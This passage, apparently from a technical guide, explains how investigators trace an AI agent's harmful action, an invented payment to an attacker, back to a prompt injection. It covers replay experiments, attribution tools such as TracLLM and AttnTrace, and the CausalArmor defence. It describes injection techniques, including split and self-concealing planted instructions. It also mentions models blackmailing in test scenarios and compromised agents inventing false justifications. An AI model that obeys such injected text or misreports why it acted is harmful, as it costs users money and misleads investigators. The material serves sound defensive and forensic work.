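| Paying | None | 100% | 0 |

Opening the page looks as important as choosing the number only because the agent then gets to choose the number again. Shah therefore picks the latest step whose interval excludes zero and calls it the point of commitment. Here that step is submitting the number, the last point at which a new draw could still have saved the money.

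The result identifies a decision, but to find the input behind it, the investigator still has to edit what the agent had read before it submitted the number. The confound doesn't affect the comparison of 41 payments with 3, because both sets of replays start at the same point and resample the same later steps.

Shah's rule is sensitive to the number of runs. With only five, there is a 33% chance that the agent submits the attacker's number every time, and the decisive step would then show no effect. A very large number of runs is also a problem, because the rule doesn't account for the size of the effect. If the agent also backed out of the payment in 2% of redraws at the payment step, then with enough runs that step's interval would exclude zero. The rule would then select the payment step, even though redrawing the choice of number saves the money about ten times as often. An investigator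 should look at the size of the effect at every step, not just the one the rule selects.

Shah validated the method only on synthetic models with causes he had planted. In a three-step model whose middle step decided the outcome, the method identified that step, and redrawing the third step had no significant effect. This is a useful check on the calculation. Shah also shows the software's report on a customer-support agent that had absorbed an injection, but only as a demonstration. The method's accuracy on real agents is unknown.

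*Before the Fall* asks when in a run failure became likely. Its method, Delta-Minimal Failing Prefixes, replays the agent from the end of a prefix (the run up to some point) and compares the probability of failure with that from the very beginning:

Δₖ = P(failure | continue from step k) − P(failure | start again)

The researchers applied the method to 25 failed runs by small local agents that handled calendars, refunds, files and inventory. In 13 runs, they found a point partway through at which failure became more likely. Another 5 were failures from the start, which they attribute to the agents' limited ability, and 7 were unstable when replayed. They also planted subtle faults in the evidence, memory or tool arguments of other runs and examined 50 that failed. Only 7 of these had a clear point like this, while 20 were failures from the start and 23 were unstable. They conclude that such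 a method should report its uncertainty rather than assign a root cause to every failure.

The method could miss the attack on the supplier's page. If the agent always opens the page, the risk is already 80% at the start and doesn't rise when the agent reads it, so the case would look like a failure of the agent's ability. If the agent instead opened the page in only half its runs, and in the other half paid the attacker 30% of the time because of the email, the risk would be 55% at the start and 80% after the agent had read the page. That rise would be a reason to test the page, but only an edit could show that its contents were responsible.

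### Controls

A difference between two sets of replays can come from the editing procedure itself. Researchers in other fields check for this with a negative control, also called a placebo test. As *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms* (2026) explains, they apply the same method where there should be no effect, and if one appears, they have reason to doubt the main result.

For the invented payment, the investigator could run three controls of 50 replays each:

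| Control | Expected payments to the attacker | What another result would suggest |
|---|---|---|
| Reword the page's list of delivery areas and leave the attacker's text alone | About 41 | Any edit to the page changes the agent's behaviour |
| Swap in the clean page, then put the altered one back | About 41 | The editing software changes something besides the page |
| Change the employee's request to "do not pay this invoice" | Close to 0 | The edits aren't reaching the agent, or the count of payments is wrong |

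An irrelevant edit used as a placebo must not contain text that could itself prompt the action being tested. *Feedback That Backfires* (2026) studies small models that tend to repeat a tool call they have just seen fail. Its placebo was a different failed call. This removed most of the tendency to make the original call, but not all, because the two calls shared most of their text and the model could still copy from the placebo. The comparison therefore understated the effect of the failed call's exact wording. A placebo page that contained an account number close to the attacker's would have the same problem.

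The second control comes from *Where Do Multi-Agent Systems Fail?* (2026), which replays each case from the same saved point in three versions: intact, with one component disturbed, and with that component restored. If the restored version doesn't behave like the intact one, the disturbance may not have been the only change.

The third is a positive control, an edit that the investigator already knows should work. *Before the Fall* plants lasting faults to check that its replay software registers failures. A positive control matters most when the main test finds no effect, because a broken replay would also show none. But changing the employee's request doesn't prove that an edit to a tool output reaches the model. To check that, the investigator can compare the full text sent to the model before and after the edit. *CITECHOICE* (2026), an experiment on how the presentation of search results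 affects which sources an agent cites, made this comparison automatically. Its software stopped a trial before calling the model if anything had changed besides the declared edit. All 452 trials passed this check.

Before seeing any results, the investigator should also choose the replacement, the number of runs, the rule for counting a harmful payment and the main comparison. Otherwise it is easy to stop when the difference looks large, or to try several replacements and report only the most striking result. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* warns that picking the best run after inspecting the results distorts a comparison in a similar way.

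The plan should also cover runs that crash. *CITECHOICE* reran 31 trials that hit temporary connection failures, using the same definitions, and ended with no missing results. But a run in which the agent refuses to pay is a result, and dropping it would bias the count.

Testing many inputs also raises the risk of a false positive. If ten inputs have no effect and the investigator tests each separately at the 5% level, there is about a 40% chance that at least one will look significant. Canale and Soulis compared 13 models in 78 pairs and used Holm's correction, which requires stronger evidence when there are more comparisons. None of the differences remained significant, but the models may still have differed in quality, because the intervals extended about ten points either way.

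The investigator should alternate replays of the altered and clean pages, because a hosted model can change from one day to the next. If the investigator first runs exploratory replays to learn which inputs are worth testing, the final count should exclude those replays. The investigator can then write the plan and run a fresh set.

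## When many inputs could be responsible

In the payment test, the investigator already suspected the supplier's page. A real run can contain hundreds of emails, search results and tool responses, any of which might have contributed to the harmful action. If an investigator divides the context into 200 passages and runs 50 replays with each one edited, the test takes 10,000 replays. Testing every pair of passages would take nearly a million. The investigator therefore needs a way to choose which inputs to test that takes little compute. Testing inputs one at a time can also give the wrong answer, because one input can make up for the absence of another, or two can cause harm only in combination.

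### Making a shortlist

*TracLLM* (Wang, Zou and colleagues, 2025) finds the important passages by elimination. It divides the passages into groups and scores each group by how much it raises the probability of the model's original output. It keeps the five highest-scoring groups, splits each in half, scores the halves, and repeats until each remaining group is a single passage. The score combines three measures: the effect of a group by itself, the effect of leaving it out, and its average effect when added to different combinations of the other groups.

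The TracLLM paper tested its method on 300 questions about long documents, which averaged between 10,600 and 18,400 words depending on the collection. Each document contained a planted instruction to give a particular wrong answer, repeated five times at random places, and the text was cut into 100-word passages. TracLLM then picked the five passages it rated most responsible. Between 94% and 98% of its picks contained part of the instruction (precision), and it found 77% to 84% of all such passages (recall). Recall could hardly reach 100% because TracLLM picks only five passages, and an instruction split across two passages makes both count. TracLLM took 6 to 11 minutes per output.

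*AttnTrace* (Wang, Geng and colleagues, 2025) reduced this time to between 19 and 44 seconds by using attention weights, which are numbers inside a language model that reflect how much each earlier token contributes to the model's processing of a later one. For each passage, AttnTrace averages the weights of the five tokens that receive the most attention from the output. It repeats this on 30 random subsets of the passages, because attention is divided when several passages carry the same instruction. A subset is likely to contain fewer copies of the instruction, so each copy receives more attention.

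The table compares these methods with two simpler ones. The times and the first recall column come from the test with five copies, and the second recall column comes from a test in which two planted texts had to work together.

| Method | How it scores a passage | Recall, five copies | Recall, two texts needed together | Time per output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave one out | How much less likely the output becomes without it | 13–18% | – | 182–464 s |
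| One passage alone | How likely the output is when it is the only passage | 77–83% | 14% | 4–5 s |
| TracLLM | Elimination by groups | 77–84% | 95% | 359–645 s |
| AttnTrace | Attention from the output | 78–85% | 98% | 19–44 s |

TracLLM and AttnTrace can also find false statements that contain no instruction. In tests with five invented passages among 50 search results, TracLLM's recall was 79% to 89% and AttnTrace's was 89% to 96%.

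*PromptLocate* (Jia, Liu and colleagues, 2025) looks for text that resembles an injection, without using the agent's output. It first splits the suspect text into segments wherever the meaning shifts sharply from one word to the next. A detector trained to recognize injected instructions, even in fragments, then finds the shortest opening stretch of the text that looks contaminated. The method marks the last segment of that stretch as part of an injection and repeats the search on what remains. Finally, it looks for data belonging to the attacker's task just after each marked instruction, by checking whether a segment makes the text that follows it less predictable.

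Jia and colleagues tested PromptLocate on 4,900 contaminated texts for each of seven attacks, covering 49 pairings of a legitimate task with an attacker's task. They also tested it on 949 contaminated tool results from AgentDojo. They report that it was accurate against eight existing attacks and eight designed to evade it. Finding one contaminated segment among 1,000 takes about ten calls to the detector, and the search doesn't need access to the agent's model.

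PromptLocate did much worse on long documents. On one collection, Wang, Geng and colleagues found that it marked an average of 1,173 tokens as injected, of which 1,093 were clean. They suspect that the underlying detector had not been trained on long texts. In another of their tests, DataSentinel, the detector that PromptLocate adapts, flagged every long document, including the clean ones. When they first used AttnTrace to pick three passages and gave DataSentinel only those, its false alarm rate fell to 6%, but it missed up to 21% of the attacks, depending on the type.

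### Testing the shortlist

Being on the shortlist is a reason to test an input, but it doesn't show that the input caused the harm. TracLLM always selects five passages, however many are malicious. When only one instruction was planted, it found 93% of the malicious passages, but only 24% of the passages it selected were malicious. An investigator who blamed all five would usually have been wrong about four of them.

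Attention is also weak evidence because it indicates which text the model drew on, but not what the model would have done with different text. An agent might attend closely to a malicious instruction while deciding to refuse it. Much of the attention also goes to punctuation marks, which is why AttnTrace uses only a few tokens from each passage.

Providers of closed models don't release attention weights, so Wang, Geng and colleagues analysed those models' outputs with a small open model, Llama 3.1 8B. This worked well on average. With three planted instructions, recall was 87% to 92% for eight closed and large open models, including GPT-5. But the scores reflect how the small model processes the text, and a particular agent might have processed it differently.

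A detector can correctly identify an attack that had no effect. If PromptLocate worked perfectly, it would mark the malicious text in the logs of all 26 models that Zscaler tested, even though only four of the models paid.

Another option that takes little compute is to ask a model which passages led to the output, but an attacker can interfere with the answer. When Wang, Zou and colleagues asked GPT-4o, it named 54% to 66% of the malicious passages. When those passages also told the model not to cite them, it named 33% to 40%.

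Investigators can confirm a lead by editing the input and running the agent again. Wang, Zou and colleagues ran a similar test on documents with three planted instructions. The model gave the attacker's answer 77% to 96% of the time before they deleted the five texts TracLLM had picked, and at most 3% of the time afterwards. They also planted three malicious entries among the 50 that a medical-records agent retrieved from memory. Deleting five entries cut the attack's success rate from 74–93% to 0–7%.

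Deleting five passages at once shows that at least one of them mattered, but not which. An investigator can likewise start by replacing everything on the shortlist together. If the rate of harm barely falls, the cause is probably elsewhere in the context, or the agent would have done the harm anyway. If it falls sharply, the investigator can restore the inputs in different combinations to find which ones the harm depends on. If an attacker has planted more copies of an instruction than the shortlist can hold, TracLLM can repeat its search after each deletion until the output changes. With ten planted instructions, this took 2.11 searches on average.

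### Finding where the content came in

An input confirmed as a cause may not be the original cause. If the agent took the attacker's account number from its memory, for example, the investigator also needs to know how the number got there.

Cai, Kim and Liu (2026), in *Backtracking Agent Applications Security Incidents*, define the compromise entry point as the function call in the application's code whose return value first brought in the malicious content. They identify the call by function name, file and line number, so a user can find the poisoned document to delete and a developer knows where to add logging.

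An agent's log usually records steps such as "retrieved a document", each of which can involve many function calls. In one case, GPT-Researcher, an application that writes research reports, gave a user wrong information from a poisoned knowledge base. Its code contained 1,895 calls that could have brought in outside content. The log was enough to rule out only 377 of them, and checking the remaining 1,518 by hand would have taken hours.

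The tool Origin traces how the value returned by each call moves through the program. It also sorts the program's functions into regions according to what they do, such as reading outside input, recalling stored information or assembling a prompt. Developers first have to label which functions use outside sources and which use internal ones, though a language model can draft the labels for them to check. The analyst then runs one query to find data flows between regions, such as from stored information into a prompt, and another to trace a path between two particular variables.

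In eight attack incidents on five open-source applications, an analyst using Origin identified every entry point, with a single candidate each time. Origin reduced the amount to inspect by 64% to 94% compared with the full map of data flows. These were Cai and colleagues' own case studies, so they don't show how well an outside analyst would do on an unfamiliar incident.

Some attacks span two sessions. In a case involving Quivr, a chat assistant, the attacker sent a message that the application saved in its memory, and the assistant later retrieved it while talking to another user. An investigator who replayed only the later conversation could show that the stored text changed the assistant's answer, but would still need to trace that text back to its entry point, the attacker's original message.

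Origin wouldn't work on the accounts agent in the payment example, because Cai and colleagues limit it to applications whose code fixes the order of the steps and exclude agents whose model decides what to do next. For those agents, an investigator has to trace the content back through logs, stored file histories and records of earlier sessions. With either method, the entry point shows how the content arrived, but only a replay can test whether it changed what the agent did.

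### Two inputs that can each do the harm

Suppose the attacker had also altered a business directory, so that the agent read the same false account number and instruction on two pages. The invented rates of payment to the attacker might be these:

| Supplier's page | Directory page | Rate of payment to the attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Altered | Altered | 82% |
| Clean | Altered | 80% |
| Altered | Clean | 80% |
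| Clean | Clean | 2% |

Restoring either page lowers the rate by two percentage points, which 50 replays could not distinguish from chance. An investigator who tested one page at a time would conclude that neither was responsible, although restoring both prevents nearly all the bad payments. Redundancy like this explains why the leave-one-out method performed poorly. The document contained five copies of an instruction, so removing one left four others to produce the same answer.

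Redundancy is also a problem for methods that look for a single decisive mistake. *Who Broke the System?* (Xia, Gao and colleagues, 2026) defines the decisive step in a failed run as the earliest one at which correcting a single action would have reversed the failure. If two mistakes would each have caused the failure alone, no step meets this definition.

For an injection, the simplest precaution is to search the whole context for the attacker's account number and edit every copy together. The investigator can also start with both pages clean and add the injection to one. In the invented case, adding it to either page raises the rate by 78 points.

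### Two inputs that do harm only together

Adding inputs one at a time to a clean context can also miss the cause, because some actions occur only when two inputs are present together. Wang, Zou and colleagues planted two texts in a document. One stated that Bob's favourite phrase was "No idea," and the other told the model to ignore the user's question and output Bob's favourite phrase. Neither text alone could produce the attacker's answer, so scoring each passage by itself found only 14% of the malicious passages. TracLLM found 95% because it also scores passages in combination.

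An attacker can divide an instruction further. Wang, Geng and colleagues split each instruction into four pieces and scattered the pieces through long documents. AttnTrace found 77% to 87% of the pieces when it listed five passages, and 88% to 98% when it listed ten. More than half of the passages on the longer lists contained no part of the instruction.

Removing one input at a time from the harmful context can miss redundant inputs, because another input can still trigger the action. Adding one input at a time to a clean context reveals this redundancy, but can miss inputs that cause the action only in combination, which the removal test detects. Using both tests reveals either pattern when only two inputs are involved.

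For larger groups, Wang, Zou and colleagues prove that TracLLM finds every responsible text when either all of them are needed together or any one of them is enough. The proof also requires that the output depend on nothing else, that the shortlist be long enough to hold all the responsible texts, and that the calculation use exact average effects rather than estimates. It doesn't cover mixtures, such as an agent that pays only when it has read the altered page and at least one of two false confirmations.

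### When one input acts first

Now suppose the agent reads the supplier's altered page and pays the attacker at step 9. At step 12 it opens an email with the same instruction, finds that it has already paid the invoice, and does nothing. If the page had been clean, the agent would have paid the attacker after reading the email, so the page pre-empted the email as the cause of the payment.

The replay rates could be the same as in the example of the two altered pages. Restoring the supplier's page alone would barely change how often the agent pays, because the email would then lead it to pay. Replay rates therefore can't distinguish pre-emption from redundancy, but the log shows that the agent had not yet read the email when it paid, so the email can't have caused that payment.

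The investigator can test whether the page caused the payment by restoring the clean version and withholding the email, or by stopping each replay at step 9. If the agent no longer makes the payment, the page caused it, even though the company would have lost the money anyway. Both facts may matter in a dispute over the loss.

If the agent read both the page and the email before it paid, the order of events is harder to interpret, and the investigator has to look at earlier decisions. For example, if the agent submitted the attacker's account number to the payee check before it opened the email, the page probably determined which account it chose, and the email may have made no difference.

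### The NESS test

Redundancy and pre-emption are old problems in law and philosophy. When two people independently do enough to cause the same harm, a but-for test can fail to identify either person's act as a cause. The legal scholar Richard Wright proposed the NESS test (for "necessary element of a sufficient set") as a solution in 1985, building on work by H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré. Under this test, a condition is a cause if it belongs to a set of conditions that were all present and together sufficient for the outcome, and the set would not be sufficient without it.

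The test correctly identifies both altered pages as causes. The supplier's page, the employee's request and the agent's permission to pay are together enough for the payment, even without the directory page. They are no longer enough if the supplier's page is removed, so that page is a cause. The same reasoning applies to the directory page. When two inputs cause the action only in combination, the test also identifies both as causes, because every sufficient set of conditions has to include both.

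In the pre-emption case, the email seems to pass as well, since an email and a request would normally be enough. Wright answers that the sufficient set must include every condition the process needs, and one of these is that the agent has not already paid the invoice. That condition was false by the time the agent read the email.

The philosopher Richard Fumerton and the legal scholar Ken Kress objected in 2001 that this makes the test circular. The test excludes the email only if "sufficient" means that the conditions actually caused the outcome, and causation is what the test was supposed to explain. The objection matters less to an investigator who only needs to resolve a particular case and can see from the log when each event happened.

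Chance is a bigger practical difficulty. If an agent pays the attacker 82% of the time after reading two bad inputs, the inputs are not strictly sufficient for the payment. The investigator could include the agent's random draws among the conditions, but usually doesn't know what those draws were. The investigator could instead treat a high enough rate as sufficient, but then the result depends on the cut-off. These inputs would pass with a cut-off of 80% and fail with one of 90%.

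### Halpern and Pearl's account

The computer scientist Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl defined actual causation using the structural causal models described earlier. In a simplified version that Halpern published in 2015, the fact that X had the value x is an actual cause of an outcome if three conditions hold:

1. X had the value x, and the outcome occurred.
2. There is some set of other variables (possibly none) such that, if they are held at the values they actually had, changing X would prevent the outcome.
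3. X contains nothing unnecessary, meaning that no smaller part of it satisfies the other two conditions.

The definition extends the but-for test by allowing the investigator to hold some facts of the actual run fixed. For the page and the email, let P be 1 if the page was altered and E be 1 if the email arrived. Let A and B record whether the agent acted on the page and on the email, and let Y record the payment:

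A = P
B = 1 if E = 1 and A = 0, and 0 otherwise
Y = 1 if A = 1 or B = 1

In the actual run, P, E, A and Y were 1 and B was 0. Changing P to 0 while holding B at 0 prevents the payment, so the altered page (P) was a cause. Changing E to 0 never prevents the payment, whichever other facts are held fixed, so the email (E) was not a cause.

When two pages are redundant, changing just one doesn't prevent the payment, whichever actual facts are held fixed. The 2015 definition therefore treats the pair as the cause and each page as part of it. Halpern and Pearl's 2005 definition also allows some variables to take values they didn't have. The investigator can suppose that the directory page was clean and then check whether the supplier's page matters, so each page counts as a cause by itself. For most investigations, the choice of definition only affects whether each page is called a cause or part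 of one.

One objection is that the answer depends on which variables the investigator includes in the causal model. If the model leaves out A and B, only a page, an email and a payment remain, and the case of pre-emption becomes identical to the case of redundancy. The email would then count as part of the cause of a payment the agent made before reading it. Supporters reply that such a model is missing something important, but the definition doesn't specify which variables are important.

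The philosopher Ned Hall pressed another objection in 2007, that some cases with identical equations seem to call for different answers. Suppose nobody attacks the supplier's page and the payee check is working. The money is safe if the page is honest or the check works. This has the same structure as the earlier case, in which the money was lost if either of two pages was malicious. The definition therefore counts the working check as part of the cause of the money's safety, although there was no attack for it to stop. Halpern and the philosopher Christopher Hitchcock responded by adding to the definition a ranking of situations by how normal they are. This gives more intuitive answers, but what counts as a cause can then depend on a judgement about what is normal.

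The definition also takes the random draws as given, so applying it to one logged payment requires the saved noise discussed earlier. Without that noise, the investigator can still hold part of the log fixed while editing something else, which is the main idea, but the result will be a rate over repeated runs.

### The page and the payee check

In the original payment example, the two suspect inputs were the altered page and the payee check that wrongly returned "verified". Testing every combination of good and bad inputs takes four sets of run-forward replays. The attacker's email stays in the context throughout, which is why the agent occasionally pays the attacker even when both inputs are correct. The left-hand column below repeats the earlier counts, and the right-hand column adds 50 invented replays with each page:

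| | Payee check wrongly returns "verified" | Payee check works correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Altered page | 41 of 50 (0.82) | 15 of 50 (0.30) |
| Clean page | 3 of 50 (0.06) | 1 of 50 (0.02) |

In the harmful run, restoring only the page lowers the rate by 0.76, as before. Correcting only the check lowers it by 0.52, from 0.82 to 0.30. These effects sum to 1.28, but correcting both inputs lowers the rate by only 0.80. The sum is too high because it counts many payments twice. If the agent would pay the attacker only when both inputs are bad, correcting either one prevents the payment.

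Starting from clean inputs gives a different picture. The altered page alone adds 0.28, and the wrong response alone adds 0.04. Together they add 0.80, which leaves 0.48 that appears only when both are present. This is the interaction between the two inputs:

0.82 − 0.30 − 0.06 + 0.02 = 0.48

If neither bad input ever prevents a payment to the attacker, it also follows from the rates that between 59% and 63% of the harmful payments needed both inputs, because correcting either one alone would have eliminated between 0.48 and 0.52 of the 0.82. In most of the bad runs, then, the page and the wrong response were each necessary. An investigator can report both findings without contradiction, even though the separate probabilities of necessity, about 93% for the page and 63% for the wrong response, add up to more than 100%.

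### Shapley shares

If someone insists on numbers that add up to the total, the usual choice is the Shapley value. The mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised it in 1953 to divide the gains from cooperation among the players in a game. To apply it here, the investigator imagines making the inputs bad one at a time, in every possible order, and averages how much each one raises the rate of harm. With two inputs there are two orders:

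page's share = ½ [(0.82 − 0.06) + (0.30 − 0.02)] = 0.52
check's share = ½ [(0.82 − 0.30) + (0.06 − 0.02)] = 0.28

The two shares add up to 0.80. Each share is the input's effect alone plus half of the interaction, so the page gets 0.28 + 0.24 and the check gets 0.04 + 0.24. With 50 replays in each cell, each share is uncertain by about ±0.09.

Shapley showed that only this formula satisfies four conditions:

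- The shares add up to the total effect.
- Inputs that contribute equally to every combination get equal shares.
- An input that never changes the rate gets nothing.
- If the harm is the sum of two separate amounts, each input's share is the sum of its shares of those amounts.

The requirement of equal treatment divides the interaction in half. The replays don't show that half of it belongs to the page, and someone who thought the page should get more because the agent read it first could choose a different rule.

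Shah's *Causal Agent Replay* estimates Shapley values for an agent's steps instead of its inputs. For each combination of steps, the software keeps those actions as logged, resamples the others and measures how often the run ends badly. The number of combinations doubles with every added step, so the software samples random orders of the steps and pairs each order with its reverse to reduce noise. It also reruns a combination each time it comes up, because reusing the old result would make the estimates look more certain than they are.

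Shah checked the method on an artificial model whose outcome was bad only if two steps both went wrong. The total effect was 0.91, so each step's share should have been half of that, 0.455. The estimates were 0.44 and 0.45, and close to zero for a third step that had no effect. The one-step-at-a-time estimates again added up to more than the total. Shah reports no such check on real agents.

Shapley values also depend on how the investigator lists the inputs. Suppose the agent pays the attacker only if it reads both the altered page and the wrong response. If the investigator lists these as two inputs, each gets half. If the investigator splits the page into two inputs, the false account number and the instruction, and the payment requires both, each of the three inputs gets a third. The page then accounts for two-thirds of the harm. The shares can also change if the investigator chooses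 different replacements for the inputs.

An input's share of the effect does not measure fault. Fault depends on what people knew, what they intended and what they were supposed to do, and courts have their own rules for dividing liability. The calculation includes none of this, so it can give a large share to something entirely innocent. Suppose the investigator adds the employee's request to pay a genuine invoice as a third input, and the agent never pays anyone without that request. With the same four rates, the request gets the largest share, 0.34, while the page gets 0.30 and the check gets 0.18.

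## The agent's reasoning and its stated reasons

An agent usually writes some text between reading a page and acting on it, and this text often stays in its context for later steps. In the invented case, the agent might note that the supplier has a new account, write out the number, and decide to check it and pay. If the investigator restores the clean page but leaves this note in place, the attacker's number is still in the context. The agent may still pay the attacker, and the investigator would wrongly conclude that the page did not cause the payment.

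*CausalArmor* (Kim, Parmar et al., 2026) describes a run of this kind in a simulated bank. A user asked the agent to read a file of landlord's notices and follow the instructions. The file announced a rent increase, but an attacker had added a claim that it was in "preview mode" and that the agent had to send a payment to see the rest. A filter removed the added text, but the agent had already accepted the claim in its reasoning, so it sent the money anyway. When the researchers also replaced that reasoning with a placeholder, the agent returned to the rent increase and looked up the scheduled payment it needed to change.

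Models tend to act on text in their own reasoning, even when someone else put it there. Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*, asked three open-weight models for lists such as the five greatest scientists of the 20th century. They chose questions where one name, such as Einstein, appeared in over 99% of ordinary answers, then inserted into the model's reasoning a decision to omit that name. The name appeared in 7% to 44% of the resulting answers, depending on the model and the wording. In a small case study, models described the same text as the user's wish when it was in the prompt and as their own decision when it was in their reasoning.

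Reasoning can also pass on an input's effect without mentioning the input. Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Branches*, gave a 14-billion-parameter model exam questions with a hint, such as a remark that a professor favoured answer B. For each of 40 questions, they took one piece of reasoning that had reached the hinted answer without mentioning the hint. They then copied longer and longer openings of it into a prompt without the hint and let the model finish. The more of the reasoning they copied, the more often the model gave the hinted answer, and the rise was usually gradual. An investigator therefore can't remove a page's influence just by deleting the attacker's words from the reasoning.

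### Three replays

To separate the page's effect from the effect of what the agent wrote about it, the investigator can run three kinds of replay:

1. **Edit the input and keep the reasoning.** The agent reads the clean page, followed by its original note about the altered one.
2. **Edit the input and regenerate the reasoning.** The agent reads the clean page and writes a new note.
3. **Keep the input and regenerate the reasoning.** The agent reads the altered page again and writes a new note.

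The third is the baseline for the second. The first needs its own baseline, in which both the altered page and the original note stay in place. In all four sets, the agent makes its later decisions afresh. The right-hand column below repeats the earlier counts of payments to the attacker, and the left-hand column adds invented ones:

| | Original note kept | New note written |
|---|---|---|
| Altered page | 46 of 50 | 41 of 50 |
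| Clean page | 27 of 50 | 3 of 50 |

With the original note in place, restoring the page seems to prevent fewer than half of the bad payments. Under monotonicity, the probability of necessity would be 41%, compared with 93% when the agent writes a new note. The 41% measures only what the page adds once the agent has already written down the attacker's number. With the clean page, the note itself raises the rate of bad payments from 6% to 54%.

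Other cases could produce different patterns:

| Clean page, original note | Clean page, new note | Altered page, new note | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | Low | High | The page caused the payment, largely through the note. |
| Low | Low | High | The page caused the payment, and the note alone was not enough. |
| High | High | High | The agent did not need this page to pay the attacker. |
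| High | Low | Low | The original note was unusual, and the payment depended on it. |

The last pattern does not rule out the page as a cause. A page that rarely leads to a bad payment may still have been necessary for this one, so the investigator should run more replays to look for a small effect.

The second pattern can also arise because the clean page contradicts the note and the agent stops to ask about it. Macar and colleagues found that models often disregard text they would not have written themselves. The researchers inserted sentences meant to discourage blackmail into the reasoning of models that were about to commit it in a test scenario. Sentences written by hand or copied from other runs had almost no effect. Sentences with similar meanings that the model had generated at that point had much larger effects, and eliminated the blackmail for some models and sentence types. An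 investigator who wants to test a different note should therefore sample several from the agent and choose a suitable one, instead of writing it by hand.

To regenerate the reasoning, the investigator has to restart the agent before it first reacts to the page. Later tool calls, such as the agent's query to the payee check, can also contain copies of the page's content.

### CausalArmor

While an agent is running, Kim and colleagues' defence, CausalArmor, removes inputs to find out which one is causing an action. It also removes the reasoning that followed a suspicious input. It checks only privileged actions, such as sending a message or running code, which can do serious or irreversible harm.

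When the agent proposes such an action, CausalArmor removes the user's request from the context and calculates how much less likely the action becomes. It then puts the request back and does the same for each tool result in turn. If C is the full context, the support that source X gives to action Y is

Δ_X(Y) = log P(Y | C) − log P(Y | C without X)

CausalArmor divides this by the number of tokens in Y, so that long tool calls don't get higher scores just for being long. Writing the result as Δ̄, with U for the user's request and S for a tool result, it flags S if

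Δ̄_S > Δ̄_U − τ

With the default setting, τ = 0, the method flags any tool result that supports the action more than the user's request does. Raising τ makes it flag more tool results.

Suppose a user asks for a summary of the day's emails, and the agent proposes forwarding a passport number with probability 0.6. Removing the user's request lowers the probability to 0.5, and removing one of the emails lowers it to 0.001. The request's support is log(0.6/0.5), or about 0.2, and the email's is log(0.6/0.001), or about 6.4. The email is the main influence, so CausalArmor flags it.

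The invented payment is harder to catch. The agent would almost never pay anyone without the employee's request. If removing the request cut the probability of the payment from 0.8 to 0.001, the request's support would be about 6.7. In the hard case, removing the page cuts the probability to 0.1, so the page's support is about 2.1 and CausalArmor would not flag it at the default setting. The agent's earlier notes could lower the page's support further, because they stay in the context when CausalArmor removes the page.

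After flagging a tool result, CausalArmor has a language model remove the instructions and keep the facts. It then replaces everything the agent wrote after the first flagged result with a placeholder, and the agent chooses its action again. Across all the models and attacks tested, attacks succeeded 0.29% of the time with this masking and 1.75% without it. Agents also completed a slightly larger share of harmless tasks with masking, 75.1% compared with 74.6%.

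Kim and colleagues tested three models on AgentDojo, with three ways of wording the injections:

| Agent's model | Attack success without defence | Attack success with CausalArmor | Harmless tasks completed without defence | Harmless tasks completed with CausalArmor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 7.1–32.5% | 0.4–0.6% | 53.6% | 56.3% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 2.3–19.0% | 0–0.5% | 89.4% | 82.5% |
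| Gemini 3 Pro | 5.1–8.9% | 0–0.1% | 92.8% | 86.6% |

Harmless tasks took 22% to 30% longer with CausalArmor. Kim and colleagues describe performance on these tasks as close to that of undefended agents, although the two stronger models' completion rates were six to seven percentage points lower.

They also used DoomArena, a harder test in which an attacking model reads the conversation and rewrites a shop's product database accordingly. Attacks on Gemini 3 Pro succeeded 88.9% of the time without a defence and 3.7% with CausalArmor. PiGuard, a trained injection detector, reduced the rate to 5.6%, but the agent then completed only 55.1% of harmless tasks, compared with 71.0% with CausalArmor.

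Since commercial APIs usually don't provide the necessary probabilities, CausalArmor calculates them with a small open model, Gemma 3 12B. Kim and colleagues tested how well this substitute helped block attacks, but not whether each score matched the one the agent's own model would give, so an investigator should treat the scores as leads to confirm by replay. Removing one source at a time can also miss redundant inputs, and a source's influence on an action doesn't show whether the user had authorized that action.

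### What CausalArmor's guarantee assumes

Kim and colleagues prove an upper limit on the chance that an agent takes any malicious privileged action during a run of T steps:

P(attack succeeds) ≤ T × M × e^−(β + γ)

M is the number of malicious actions available, and β and γ stand for two assumptions:

- With the cleaned outside text removed altogether, the model prefers the action the user wants to every malicious one, by a gap of at least β in log probability.
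- After cleaning, the outside text supports every malicious action less than it supports the right one, by at least γ.

With ten steps, five malicious actions and β + γ = 10, the limit is about 0.2%. With β + γ = 3, it exceeds 100% and is therefore uninformative.

The second assumption is close to assuming that the cleaning works. Kim and colleagues support it by showing that cleaning sharply reduces the influence of injected text. They support the first by noting that the models usually do the right thing when there is no attack. They do not measure β or γ for every malicious action. Leftover reasoning could make the first assumption false, because an agent that has already accepted the attacker's instruction may prefer the malicious action even after the page is gone. Masking that reasoning is meant to prevent this.

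The proof also counts malicious actions by tool. In the invented case, only the account number differs, so the count would have to include every account the attacker might use.

### Testing what the agent says

After the loss, the employee might ask the agent why it paid that account. The agent could answer that it followed the supplier's page, or that the user wanted the payment. He et al. warn against relying on such answers, because a compromised agent can invent a justification and an attacker can supply one in the injected text.

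An investigator can test the answer by turning it into a prediction. "I followed the page" implies that the agent would usually not have paid the attacker after reading the clean page. The investigator can compare this with replays in which the agent writes its reasoning afresh:

| | Clean page prevents most payments to the attacker | Clean page makes little difference |
|---|---|---|
| **The agent says it followed the page** | The replays support the stated reason. | The replays contradict it, unless another input could have had the same effect. |
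| **The agent says the user wanted the payment** | The agent left out a cause. | The page was not needed, but the stated reason is still untested. |

Anyone reading the log might have suspected that the page caused the action, so agreement in the top-left case does not show that the agent has insight into its own workings.

In the bottom-left case, the agent's answer is partly true, because the employee did ask it to pay the invoice. The replays contradict the answer only if it means that the page made no difference. To check whether the employee supplied the attacker's account number, the investigator only needs to read the request. In the bottom-right case, the investigator can test the stated reason by editing the request, for example by adding that the agent may pay only the account printed on the invoice.

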